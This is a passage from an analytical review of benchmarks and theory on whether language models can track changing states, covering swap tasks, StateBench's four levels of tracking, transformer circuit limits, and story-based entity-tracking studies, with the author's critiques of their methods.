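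Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 100% on the old task to 9.0% on the new one. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o scored 14.0%, which is about chance. Kazemi and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek R1 scored 6.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its "high" reasoning setting, scored 49.5% and was the only one of the 12 models to do clearly better than guessing. Most models scored low even though all the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

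These scores reflect limits on output length as well as tracking ability. Kazemi and colleagues looked at some of the models' reasoning and found that the models usually updated the state after every swap instead of cancelling pairs first, and sometimes reached the output limit. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached it on 25% of the questions. This helps explain how models can score below chance, since a model that never reaches an answer can't get credit for a lucky guess. Because of this problem, they left the task out of their analysis of text length.

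Running out of space can't fully explain Gemini's low score, though. It didn't run out on 75% of the questions, and even if all of its correct answers were among those, its accuracy on them would be only 12%, which is no better than guessing. Kazemi and colleagues describe another mistake that would produce wrong answers at any length. When asked about one person, some models ignore every swap that doesn't involve that person, although those swaps can change the answer.

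Cancelling swaps can also lead to errors. In one answer Rezaee and colleagues reproduce from a similar test, Llama 3 70B correctly identified three consecutive swaps between the same two people but concluded that nothing had changed. Only an even number of identical swaps cancels out, so the two people should have ended up in each other's places.

Kazemi and colleagues kept making each task harder until two Google reference models both scored below 70%. They acknowledge that this biases the benchmark towards those models' weaknesses. The resulting shuffled-objects task tests memory for labels and the ability to work efficiently through a long text, as well as tracking. The scores are from models available by early 2025, and the frontier models of 2026 may score higher.

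### LinearWorld, HandSwap and Lights

Rezaee and colleagues had a different complaint about the BIG-bench task: it varies the number of swaps too little. Because the number of swaps always equals the number of people, comparing the three versions can't separate the effect of more operations from the effect of more entities. Their own benchmark, published in November 2025, keeps the number of entities fixed and varies the number of operations from zero to ten.

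The benchmark has three tasks:

| Task | Initial state | Operation | Question | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearWorld | Three people stand at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line | Two people swap positions | Is one person to the left or right of another? | 1 in 2 |
| HandSwap | Three people hold an apple, a banana and nothing | Two people swap what they hold | What is one person holding? | 1 in 3 |
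| Lights | Three rooms have lights that are on or off | Someone presses one of five switches | Is the light in one room on or off? | 1 in 2 |

LinearWorld and HandSwap are the same problem in different words, since both rearrange three items among three places. Rezaee and colleagues included both so that the results would depend less on one wording. The Lights task is different because a press can override all earlier presses. In one of their prompts, switch 5 turns off the lights in all three rooms, and switch 1 affects only rooms A and B. If someone presses switches 3, 5, 5 and 1, the light in room C is off. A solver needs to find only the last press that affected room C.

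For each task, a program generated 50 sequences of ten operations. The researchers asked a question at the start of each sequence and after every operation. Each accuracy figure covers one of these points across the 50 sequences, so it is based on 50 questions and can easily be off by several percentage points by chance. They tested five models with one solved example in the prompt. GPT-4o and the two Llama 3 models are from 2024, and GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are older.

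The next table shows some of the HandSwap results, with the proportion of correct answers broken down by total number of operations. All figures except those in the last row are from Rezaee and colleagues.

| System | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
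| Llama 3 70B, asked for reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Stateless baseline | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Last-partner rule (calculated) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

With no swaps, all the models answered every HandSwap question correctly, but the smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, was right only 46% of the time on LinearWorld. Its LinearWorld scores with swaps therefore can't be evidence about tracking, because it couldn't reliably answer "left" or "right" even when nobody had moved.

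When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, Llama 3 70B handled one swap perfectly but was close to the stateless baseline by the third. It averaged 0.32 from three to ten swaps, compared with 0.34 for the baseline. Rezaee and colleagues conclude that models that fail on longer sequences still follow the state to some extent. On HandSwap, that is true for one or two swaps, but the scores don't support it for longer sequences. The scores also don't show whether Llama had gone back to repeating the initial description or was guessing at random, because the stateless baseline and random guessing are equally accurate with three people.

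A simple shortcut would produce almost the same results as Llama's. Suppose a solver finds the last swap that involved the target and answers with whatever the target's partner held at the start. If the target never swapped, the solver gives the target's original item. In the apple-and-banana example, this rule would wrongly give C the apple. If all pairs are equally likely to swap, its accuracy after $k$ swaps, for $k$ of at least one, is

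$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{k-1}.$$

That gives 1.00, 0.56 and 0.41 after one, two and three swaps, compared with Llama's 1.00, 0.58 and 0.38. A perfect score after one swap, followed by 0.58 after two, is therefore not evidence that a model can carry a state from one swap to the next. The match doesn't prove that Llama used this rule, since the samples are small and other mistakes could lead to similar scores.

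The prompt may not have helped. In the solved example for HandSwap, B and C swap and then swap back, so B ends up with the banana it started with. A model that ignored both swaps would get the example right. The Lights example has the same weakness, because the light in question is off at both the beginning and the end.

Performance was very different on Lights. The following averages, calculated from Rezaee and colleagues' published figures, cover sequences of three to ten operations.

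| System | LinearWorld | HandSwap | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless baseline | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 70B, asked for reasoning | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Llama 3 70B did about as well as the stateless baseline on both swap tasks but far better on Lights, although the sequences were equally long. This suggests that the number of operations wasn't the model's only difficulty. The result of a swap always depends on earlier operations, whereas a switch in Lights can make them irrelevant.

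GPT-4o was almost perfect on all three tasks even when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning. Rezaee and colleagues conclude that it wrote out its reasoning anyway, because its replies tended to be longer when there were more operations. On LinearWorld, the correlation between reply length and number of operations was 0.85 without a request for reasoning and 0.91 with one, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If GPT-4o had replied with just "banana" or "left", its replies would have been about as long after ten swaps as after one. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that it can track ten swaps without writing anything down.

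The correlation for Llama 3 70B was 0.35 without the request and 0.79 with it. So Llama's results without the request are closer to a test of answering directly, though it too may sometimes have written down steps. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a model wrote no steps. GPT-3.5's correlation was only 0.04 even when the prompt asked for reasoning, which means its replies didn't get longer as the number of swaps increased.

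## Why are some kinds of change harder to track than others?

Llama 3 70B did far better on Lights than on swaps, probably because a switch, unlike a swap, can make earlier operations irrelevant. Algebra makes this difference precise and gives a way to rank other kinds of change.

### A text as a product of operations

Doing one operation and then another has the same effect as doing a single combined operation. For example, pressing an ordinary light switch twice has the same effect as not pressing it at all. Mathematicians write this kind of combination as multiplication, so a text with the operations $m_1$ to $m_n$ corresponds to the product

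$$m_1 \cdot m_2 \cdot \ldots \cdot m_n.$$

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) treat state tracking as a word problem, with each change to the state as an element. In algebra, a word is a string of elements, and the word problem is to work out which single element their product equals. Applying that product to the initial state gives the final state.

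In the simplest example, 0 stands for doing nothing and 1 for flipping a light switch. The string 0011 equals 0, because the two flips cancel out. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so a solver only has to check whether the number of flips is odd or even.

The standard hard example is $S_5$, the set of all 120 permutations of five items. In the notation of *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), 42315 exchanges the first and fourth items. Every permutation can be made by a sequence of swaps, so a text that describes only swaps can still produce all 120.

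The order of the swaps matters in $S_5$, so counting them is not enough to solve it. Suppose five cups hide the objects A, B, C, D and E, and the text describes two swaps.

| Order of the swaps | Start | After one swap | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups 1 and 2, then cups 2 and 3 | A B C D E | B A C D E | B C A D E |
| Cups 2 and 3, then cups 1 and 2 | A B C D E | A C B D E | C A B D E |

A ends up in the third place if cups 1 and 2 go first, and in the second place otherwise.

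An ordinary computer program can do this easily. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) describes such problems as easy for finite automata, simple machines that read one symbol at a time and store only their current state, drawn from a fixed set. For $S_5$, 120 states are enough. The task becomes difficult when a system has to reach the answer in a fixed number of stages.

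### The theoretical limit on transformers

A transformer processes all the words of its input in parallel, through a fixed number of layers, so it goes through the same number of successive stages for ten swaps as for ten thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a family of fixed-depth circuits made of threshold gates can reproduce anything a transformer computes in a single pass, as long as the transformer's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

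The problems that these fixed-depth circuits can solve form a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. A second class, $\mathsf{NC}^1$, allows the circuit's depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. The $S_5$ word problem is one of the hardest in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, meaning that any other problem in the class can be converted into it. So if any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$ is outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the $S_5$ word problem is too, and no transformer of fixed depth can solve it for texts of every length.

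Most specialists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they were the same, the argument against transformers would fail.

Even if the assumption is true, the limit concerns only texts of unlimited length. A solver can combine neighboring operations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, because grouping doesn't change the product. Eight operations take three rounds, and 64,000 take 16. A transformer with a few dozen layers might have enough depth for that, if training taught it to use its layers this way.

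The limit also requires at least five items. Permutations of three or four items belong to a simpler family called soluble (or solvable), so the limit can't explain why models failed at swaps among three people. The limit also covers only a single pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal exclude models that condition on their own earlier output, such as those that write out their reasoning. A transformer that writes out its steps can in principle combine permutations of any number of items with one or two layers, according to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025).

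In practice, models fail on problems too short for length to be the cause. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tests models on $S_5$ problems, in which each event is a permutation of five items. Without visible reasoning, a model with 0.8 billion parameters solved 296 of 299 one-event problems but only 2 of 299 two-event problems. A model with 27 billion parameters solved 3 of 100 two-event problems without visible reasoning and 96 of 100 when it wrote out intermediate steps. When it failed without those steps, it typically repeated the latest event as its answer.

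Research on what transformers learn easily may be more relevant to such failures. The light-switch problem is well within $\mathsf{TC}^0$, yet transformers struggle to learn it for long inputs. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, relate this to sensitivity, which is the number of places in the input where a single change would alter the answer:

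$$s(f,x) = \left|\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\}\right|.$$

Here $f$ is the function to compute, $x$ is a string of zeros and ones, and $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with its $i$-th digit flipped. The light-switch problem with $N$ entries always has sensitivity $N$, because changing any entry changes the result. If every operation overwrites the one before, the sensitivity is only 1. Amiri and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin, who showed that a transformer can represent a highly sensitive function on long inputs only with very finely balanced parameters, which training rarely finds.

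### The four levels of StateBench

Theoretical work has focused on $S_5$, although many practical tasks may need only simpler kinds of state tracking. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, a preprint from November 2026, therefore sorts state tracking into four levels and introduces StateBench, a benchmark with items at every level.

| Level | Name in the preprint | Example in code | What a solver has to find |
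|---|---|---|---|
| Writing once | r-trivial | `let x = 4` | The only value that x ever gets |
| Overwriting | aperiodic | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | The latest value |
| Self-update | soluble | `x = x + 5` | The latest value written directly, plus everything added since |
| Exchange | general finite | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | Where the value came from, through every exchange on the way |

The levels come from a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which shows that any finite system of operations breaks down into a few basic kinds of component, roughly as a whole number breaks down into primes. Overwriting needs only components that hold a value until a new one replaces it. Self-update also needs counters that return to zero after a fixed number of steps. Exchange needs components in which the order of operations matters, and no combination of counters can imitate these components.

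The two easier levels differ from the two harder ones in what happens when an operation is repeated. Setting x to 4 a second time changes nothing, but adding 5 again or repeating an exchange changes the state again. The preprint calls the harder kinds of tracking periodic because the state can keep cycling.

In this scheme, the main boxes task and Lights are both overwriting tasks. Every operation in the boxes task names the object that moves, so the last sentence about an object gives its location. The MoveContents variant is harder, because three moves through an empty box can exchange the contents of two others. Formally, swaps among three people belong to the self-update level, and swaps among five or seven belong to the exchange level.

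### How one sequence becomes four items

A comparison between levels would mean little if the harder items were also longer or had more variables. The designers of StateBench therefore derive all four versions of an item from one source sequence, which mixes exchanges with 1 to 64 overwriting operations. An exchange takes three lines, because it goes through a temporary variable. Suppose that a is 3, b is 7 and the temporary variable t is 5, and that additions wrap around at 100, so that 103 becomes 3. Exchanging a and b then gives these four versions:

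| Exchange (the source) | Self-update | Overwriting | Writing once |
|---|---|---|---|
| `t = a` | `t = t + 98` | `t = 3` | `t = 5` |
| `a = b` | `a = a + 4` | `a = 7` | `a = 3` |
| `b = t` | `b = b + 96` | `b = 3` | `b = 7` |

The exchange, self-update and overwriting versions all end with `a` equal to 7 and the other two variables equal to 3. The write-once version only repeats the initial values, so a stateless baseline would get every write-once item right. A high score on these items shows that a model can find a value in a long text, but not that it can track changes.

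StateBench has 2,720 samples per condition, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables and from 8 to 64,000 assignments. Half of the samples have fewer than about 50 assignments, but the longest have almost a million tokens (words or word fragments). The theoretical limit is relevant only to exchange samples with 8 or 16 variables, because those with 2 or 4 have too few variables to permute.

Each item comes with five possible final states, one of which is correct. A model can either choose among these, with a 20% chance of guessing right, or generate the final state itself. Each item also appears in six formats: program code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people in rooms, status lights, and "magic numbers" hidden in unrelated prose. The last format imitates RULER, an existing benchmark for long texts. In the version with people, Bob and David can trade rooms only with Taylor's help, and Taylor serves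 as the temporary variable.

### Models trained directly on the task

The designers first trained models with 275 million parameters on StateBench alone. Besides transformers, they tested Gated DeltaNet (GDN), a recurrent network, which means that it carries a stored state from word to word. At each word, GDN multiplies this state by a matrix of the form

$$I - \beta k k^{\top},$$

apart from an overall scaling factor, and then adds new information. Here $k$ is a direction of length one that depends on the current word. With $\beta = 1$, the network erases whatever it had stored in that direction, which is what overwriting requires. With $\beta = 2$, it reverses the sign instead. If $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, this gives

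$$I - 2kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which exchanges two stored values in one step. The version called GDN⁺ limits $\beta$ to 1 and GDN± allows values up to 2.

The training sequences had 8 to 256 assignments and the test sequences had up to 64,000, which is 250 times as many.

| Architecture | Three easier levels, beyond the training length | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
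| Transformer without position information | Accuracy falls immediately | Not fully learned, even at training lengths |
| Transformer with rotary position information | Holds to roughly 10 times the training length | Not fully learned, even at training lengths |
| GDN⁺ | Perfect | Perfect at training lengths, falls immediately beyond them |
| GDN± | Perfect | Perfect at training lengths, holds to roughly 10 times |
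| Hybrids of transformer and GDN | Near-perfect | Like the GDN version they contain |

This is good evidence that the kind of change itself affects difficulty, since the versions of an item have the same number of variables and the same pattern of assignments. It also shows a gap between what an architecture can represent and what it learns. The StateBench preprint cites a proof that for every finite tracking problem, some GDN± network can solve it for text of any length, but the trained networks learned solutions that worked only up to about ten times the training length.

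Within the exchange level, even models that had learned the task also did worse on items with higher sensitivity, meaning those in which more of the steps could affect the outcome. Training on items in order of increasing sensitivity made almost no difference, though it slightly improved transformers with rotary position embeddings.

### Pretrained models and the effect of format

The preprint also reports results for models with ordinary pretraining and no training on StateBench. The largest were Olmo-3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and a hybrid of the same size. Almost all the models did well on write-once items. The two largest reached only about 90% accuracy on overwriting, and accuracy dropped noticeably on texts longer than the 8,000-token length used in most of their training. Every model was at chance on exchange at every text length.

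These figures are each model's best result in any of the six formats, so they probably overstate how well it would do in a format chosen at random. This makes the exchange result more convincing, because no model scored above chance even in its best format.

Format had a large effect at the easier levels. Small models got nearly every write-once item right in the RULER format but were near chance when the same items described spreadsheet cells. Write-once items involve no change of state, so these models must have failed to find or understand the information in the spreadsheet wording rather than failed to track changes. The 7-billion-parameter models also handled long texts better in the RULER format. A benchmark that used only spreadsheets would have made small models look much worse at tracking than one that used only the RULER format.

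### Frontier models, and whether they had room to reason

Four commercial models from September 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) all did well on writing once and overwriting. On self-update and exchange, their accuracy fell to what the preprint calls chance when inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. "Chance" here means close to zero, because these models had to generate the final state instead of choosing among five options.

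The StateBench preprint calls the models it tests reasoning models, but neither its description of the test nor its appendix gives a reasoning setting or a maximum reply length. This omission matters a great deal for items at the two harder levels. Amiri and colleagues prove that, for periodic finite-state problems, the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to input length, while non-periodic ones require no written steps. Their proof uses a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends to a single position, but it suggests that a limit on reply length could by itself produce the observed success at the two easier levels and collapse at the two harder ones.

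Lee reran part of the benchmark with its own prompt and answer parser, and recorded which replies reached a 16,384-token limit. Each row in the table covers 30 items. In the "changes listed" condition, the model only listed the changes, and a separate program applied them in order.

| Model and level | Input tokens | Correct | Replies cut off | Correct with a 65,536-token limit and high effort | Changes listed | Model could run code |
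|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, self-update | 32,000 | 17 | 13 | not tested | 29 | 30 |
| Opus 5.5, exchange | 32,000 | 4 | 24 | not tested | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, self-update | 32,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, exchange | 32,000 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 30 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna, self-update | 16,000 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna, exchange | 16,000 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 29 | 24 |

Opus finished 17 of the 30 self-update items and got all 17 right. It got the other 13 wrong, so its score of 57% reflects the limit on its replies. It finished only six exchange items, too few to judge, and got three of them right.

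In another of Lee's tests, each of five documents described 1,000 room swaps among five people, which is a long $S_5$ problem. Opus, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol all solved all five documents by reasoning alone. Opus used about 24,900 reasoning tokens per document, so the 16,384-token limit would have cut it off there too. Frontier models can therefore track at least some long sequences of swaps.

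The two GPT-6 models, by contrast, finished nearly all their replies but were still almost always wrong, and a limit four times as high made little difference. They could read the text, since they listed the changes almost perfectly, but they had difficulty combining thousands of changes into one result. Lee's conclusion needs some caution because he is promoting the method of listing changes and applying them elsewhere, and because his items came from the public dataset rather than the exact set given to the frontier models. But his main finding about GPT-6 concerns the models alone, and a score of 0 or 1 out of 30 leaves little room for sampling error.

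The StateBench results for frontier models thus combine at least two kinds of failure, which the published curves don't separate. Neither kind confirms the theoretical limit, because that limit doesn't apply to a model that writes out its reasoning.

### Do the harder levels matter in practice?

Failure at exchange would matter little in practice if most real tasks needed only overwriting. The StateBench preprint argues that real code does need the harder levels, based on each item's sensitivity, which is the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final output. Median sensitivity was 0.08 for writing once and for overwriting, 0.76 for self-update and 0.75 for exchange. In CRUXEval, a benchmark that asks models to predict what short Python functions return, many programs had very low sensitivity and many had very high sensitivity, with the rest spread out in between.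 From the high group, the preprint infers that periodic tracking is important for understanding natural code.

One problem is the choice of programs. The preprint describes CRUXEval as real-world code, but a language model, Code Llama 34B, wrote all 800 functions. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) prompted the model with the names of standard Python functions for strings, lists and dictionaries, then kept only programs that a good human programmer could work through in about a minute without extra memory. *CodeSense* (2025), a benchmark built from actual software projects, classifies CRUXEval's programs as synthetic.

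The functions are also only 3 to 13 lines long, while frontier models failed on StateBench at 10,000 tokens and above. The comparison therefore doesn't show that anyone needs exchange-level tracking at the lengths where models fail at it. Loops can make a program's execution longer than its text, but Gu and colleagues filtered out programs with long running times.

The inference from sensitivity to periodicity is also weak. The theorem behind it concerns how sensitivity grows as inputs get longer, which can't be measured on a single short program. A program can also be highly sensitive without anything periodic in it. One CRUXEval function removes every "a" from the end of a string and then every "e" from the end of what remains. Changing the string at either step can change the output, so by the preprint's measure this function should count as highly sensitive. But neither step is periodic,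 because removing the same letter twice in a row has the same effect as removing it once, just as setting x to 4 twice has the same effect as setting it once. The high score reflects only that one step feeds into the next.

Sensitivity also cannot show which of the two harder levels a program needs, because median sensitivity is almost the same for both. The difference matters because the recurrent networks trained for StateBench were perfect at self-update at every length but failed on long exchanges.

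The comparison does support the weaker claim that in many short programs most of the steps affect the result, so a model can't rely on the last line that mentions a variable. No one has measured how often long chains of exchanges occur in real software or documents. Some long records clearly don't contain them. Lee also studied public issue trackers from Apache software projects, where people record changes to fields such as a bug's planned release. He could answer each of his questions about these logs from the field's original value or its latest update, because each update overwrites the previous value.

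## Can models follow several objects through a story?

A story in which someone moves things around a room is usually an overwriting problem, like the Apache logs. Such stories should be easier than long chains of swaps, as long as a model can track several objects without confusing them and understand ordinary sentences about them.

### Early tests with stories and procedures

One of the oldest tests of this kind is in bAbI, a collection of 20 artificial question-answering tasks from 2015. In its first task, people move between places, and after every three sentences the model must answer a question about where one of them is (Özyurt, Arkhmammadova and Yuret, 2025, *Locations of Characters in Narratives*). A program generates the texts, so they don't read like natural stories.

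ProPara instead uses paragraphs about scientific processes. One might describe how water evaporates, rises and condenses to form rain, and a solver would have to track the water's form and location. Singh, Bai and Wang (2023), in *Entity Tracking via Effective Use of Multi-Task Learning Model and Mention-guided Decoding*, trained T5 on this dataset to answer separate questions about state and location. High scores on such tests didn't always come from tracking. Gupta and Durrett (2019), in *Effective Use of Transformer Networks for Entity Tracking*, got the best results at the time on scientific processes and on detecting ingredients in recipes, but reported that their models mostly relied on "shallow context clues" and didn't form complex representations of the steps in between.

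### Factual questions in theory-of-mind stories

Many other story tests come from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. In the classic story, someone moves an object while another character is out of the room, and the question is where the absent character will look for it. Answering requires knowing where the object was and where it went, so researchers often add questions about both locations.

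The stories in ToMi, a widely used set from 2019, allow only three actions: entering a room, leaving it, and moving an object to a container. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) added many more, such as carrying an object to another room or salting an apple. Its program, ExploreToM, searches for stories of up to 15 actions that a particular model gets wrong. About half of its questions have an answer every character would agree on, so the model only needs to know what happened. On these, Llama 3.1 70B scored 31%, GPT-4o 37% and Mixtral 26%. All three scored 18 to 21 points higher on questions where the characters' beliefs could differ.

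Sclar and colleagues conclude that language models lack robust state tracking. A human annotator agreed with 99% of a sample of the labels, so labeling errors don't explain the low scores. But the search was designed to pick stories that the models failed on, so the scores are closer to a worst case than to typical performance. The gap between the two groups is also hard to interpret, because they may contain different proportions of questions that need only a yes or no and questions that need the name of a place.

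Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, generate much longer stories without selecting for ones that models fail on. In their StorySim benchmark, eight characters move among six places over 100 events, each described in a short sentence such as "Charlie enters room_3." One factual question asks where a character went after being in the same room as two others. To answer it, a model has to track all three characters to find when they were together, then find where the first one went next.

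GPT-5.4, tested in March 2026, got 19 of 100 such questions wrong. In 10 of those 19 stories, it gave the right place when asked about a character's belief instead, although both questions have the same answer. So some of its mistakes probably came from the wording of the factual question rather than from losing track of the characters. Another version of the stories replaced the people with objects that someone moved. The GPT and Qwen models did about as well with objects as with people, but DeepSeek V4 Flash did much better with objects.

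GPT-4 did better on StorySim's factual questions when the stories had more characters. Getachew and Saparov suggest that a larger cast prompts the model to track the story more accurately. A simpler possibility, which Sclar and colleagues raise about a similar result of their own, is that each character does less when a story of the same length has more characters.

Neither benchmark systematically varies the order in which a story mentions the possible answers. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) varies this order across 192 short passages. Each passage names an object's old and new places twice, and the set covers every order of first and last mentions, so a model that always copies the most recently named place will often be wrong. The researchers added factual endings such as "At the end of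 the story, the shovel was in the" and compared the probabilities of the right and wrong completions.

They tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Accuracy generally rose earlier on the factual questions than on the belief questions, and ended up higher. However, the largest model they tested, OLMo 2 13B, didn't treat the facts consistently. When asked about the character who had moved the object, it still leaned towards the old place if another character had missed the move, even though the character who moved the object must know where it is, regardless of what anyone else saw.

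These passages follow only one object. The most detailed recent study of several objects in ordinary-sounding stories is by Drożdż and Heilbron, who also tested people on the same material.

### Five levels of tidying up

Every story in the study is about someone tidying a room. A program fills templates with one of six names, objects from a list of 12, and four places: a bag, a basket, a box and a drawer. The templates have five levels of complexity.

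| Level | Objects | Places | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Dora puts a book into the basket. |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Lila puts a bookmark into the bag, then moves it to the drawer. |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Sophia puts a key into the basket and notices a photo there. She moves the key to the box and the photo to the bag. |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | Mia puts a pen into the box and notices a coin in the drawer. She moves the coin to the basket, finds a wallet there and puts it into the box. |
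| 5 | 4 | 4 | Emma puts a wallet into the bag and notices a key in the box. She moves the key to the drawer, finds a watch there and puts it into the basket. She then moves a postcard from the basket to the box. |

An irrelevant sentence, such as one about Emma stretching, comes next, followed by the question. People and models both answer in two formats, explicit and implicit. The explicit prompt for models forbids reasoning, so they can't write out steps. In the implicit format, people choose directly between two continuations of the story.

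Stories at higher levels are longer, so accuracy might fall simply because more text separates the question from the sentence that answers it. To check for this, Drożdż and Heilbron vary which object the question is about. In a level 4 story, it can be the first, second or third. If recency mattered most, accuracy should be highest for the object mentioned last.

They made two more versions of the stories for the models. One replaces the objects' names with invented words, so a key becomes a "kel" and a wallet a "gallel". The other uses objects that don't belong in the scene, including a squid, a volcano and happiness. If models succeeded only because keys often turn up in boxes in their training text, their accuracy should drop on both versions.

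### How people and models did

The researchers recruited 48 native English speakers online. For each format, they excluded anyone who scored below 50% on it, which left 41 people in the explicit format and 43 in the implicit one. Participants took only levels 1 to 4 because a pilot had shown that level 4 was already demanding.

| Format | Level 1 | Level 4 | All four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 87.2% | 65.0% | 75.3% |
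| Implicit | 89.0% | 76.0% | 79.3% |

Each extra level cut the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by about 32%. The effect of complexity remained after controlling for the target's position, which had no statistically significant effect of its own. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that people's accuracy falls with a story's complexity, not its length.

The evidence supports only part of this. Varying the target tests whether recency matters, but it doesn't separate complexity from length, because every story at a higher level is also longer. Adding irrelevant sentences to the simple stories would have separated the two. The recency result is also uncertain. The estimate was in the direction of a recency effect (p = 0.10), but its margin of error runs from no effect to a 50% increase in the odds with each step towards the end of the story.

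The models read 50 stories for each combination of level and target, or 550 per format. Two of the model families are fully open, with published training data. In the Pythia family, accuracy on the implicit format rose steadily with size, from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. With two choices and 550 stories, 53.5% is barely distinguishable from guessing, so the claim that all the base models showed substantial tracking doesn't hold for the smallest one.

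OLMo 2 did better at small sizes. Its base model with 1 billion parameters scored 88.5%, close to a Pythia model 12 times as large. Size isn't the only difference between the families, since OLMo 2 models were trained on roughly ten times as much text as Pythia, according to Rivière and colleagues. At higher levels of complexity, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 18 points lower and the 13-billion one only 7 points lower. The 32-billion base model did worse than the 13-billion one, which Drożdż and Heilbron suspect is due to changes in how its developers trained it. They left it out when estimating the effect of size, so their estimate for OLMo 2 is based on just three models.

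Instruction tuning raised OLMo 2's explicit accuracy by up to 52.4 points, but it didn't improve implicit accuracy and sometimes reduced it. The 1-billion-parameter model's implicit accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron infer that tuning teaches a model to express what it has tracked but doesn't improve the tracking itself.

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored near 100% at every level in both formats. Accuracy with invented words or odd objects stayed within three points of the standard version for every model family, even though the models assigned stories with invented words probabilities at least $10^{17}$ times lower than the standard ones.

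### Would copying be enough?

The study's appendix gives an example of every combination of level and target in both formats, for a total of 22 stories. That is enough to test some shortcuts by hand. The next table applies three rules to the 11 explicit examples.

| Rule | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the first place where the target was | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
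| Answer with the last place named in the story | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Find the last sentence that names the target and answer with the last place in it | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

The third rule also works for all 11 implicit examples. It is partly legitimate, since any overwriting task requires finding the latest update, but a solver can follow it without tracking any other object or knowing where the target was before. At levels 4 and 5, the first object never moves after the character puts it down, and no target in any of the examples changes place more than once. The higher levels therefore add sentences to search through without lengthening the history a solver must follow.

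The versions with invented objects rule out guesses based on where things usually belong, as the researchers intended. But a solver could still copy the answer from the last sentence about the object, because it can find the last sentence about a "gallel" as easily as the last one about a wallet.

Drożdż and Heilbron introduce their subject with the example of someone taking a key out of a box that contains nothing else. A reader knows without being told that the box is now empty. None of their example questions requires such an inference, because the answer is always in the same sentence as the target. A story in which Emma emptied the bag into a drawer would require one, as the MoveContents variant does for boxes.

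The implicit examples are easier still. In 9 of the 11 pairs, the false continuation has the character pick up the target from a place that never shares a sentence with it. In three of those, the story doesn't mention the place at all. A model that only associated objects with the places named beside them would get all nine right. Only the remaining two pairs, one at level 2 and one at level 3, test whether the model knows which of the target's two places is the current one. A model that guessed on those two would score

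$$\frac{9 + 2 \times 0.5}{11} \approx 91\%,$$

which is more than the best Pythia model achieved. With one example per combination, this is a rough estimate, and the models can't have been following the rule exactly, because their accuracy fell at higher levels and the rule's wouldn't. But it means that a score of 80% or 90% in this format could come largely from binding, with little use of the order of events.

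In all 11 pairs, the two continuations also end with different destinations, the same flaw as in the item about Emma's wallet. Stopping both continuations after the first place, as in "picked up the wallet from the bag" or "from the box", would remove that problem. The choice would be a much better test of tracking if the wrong answer were the target's previous place whenever the target has one.

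### How strong is the human baseline?

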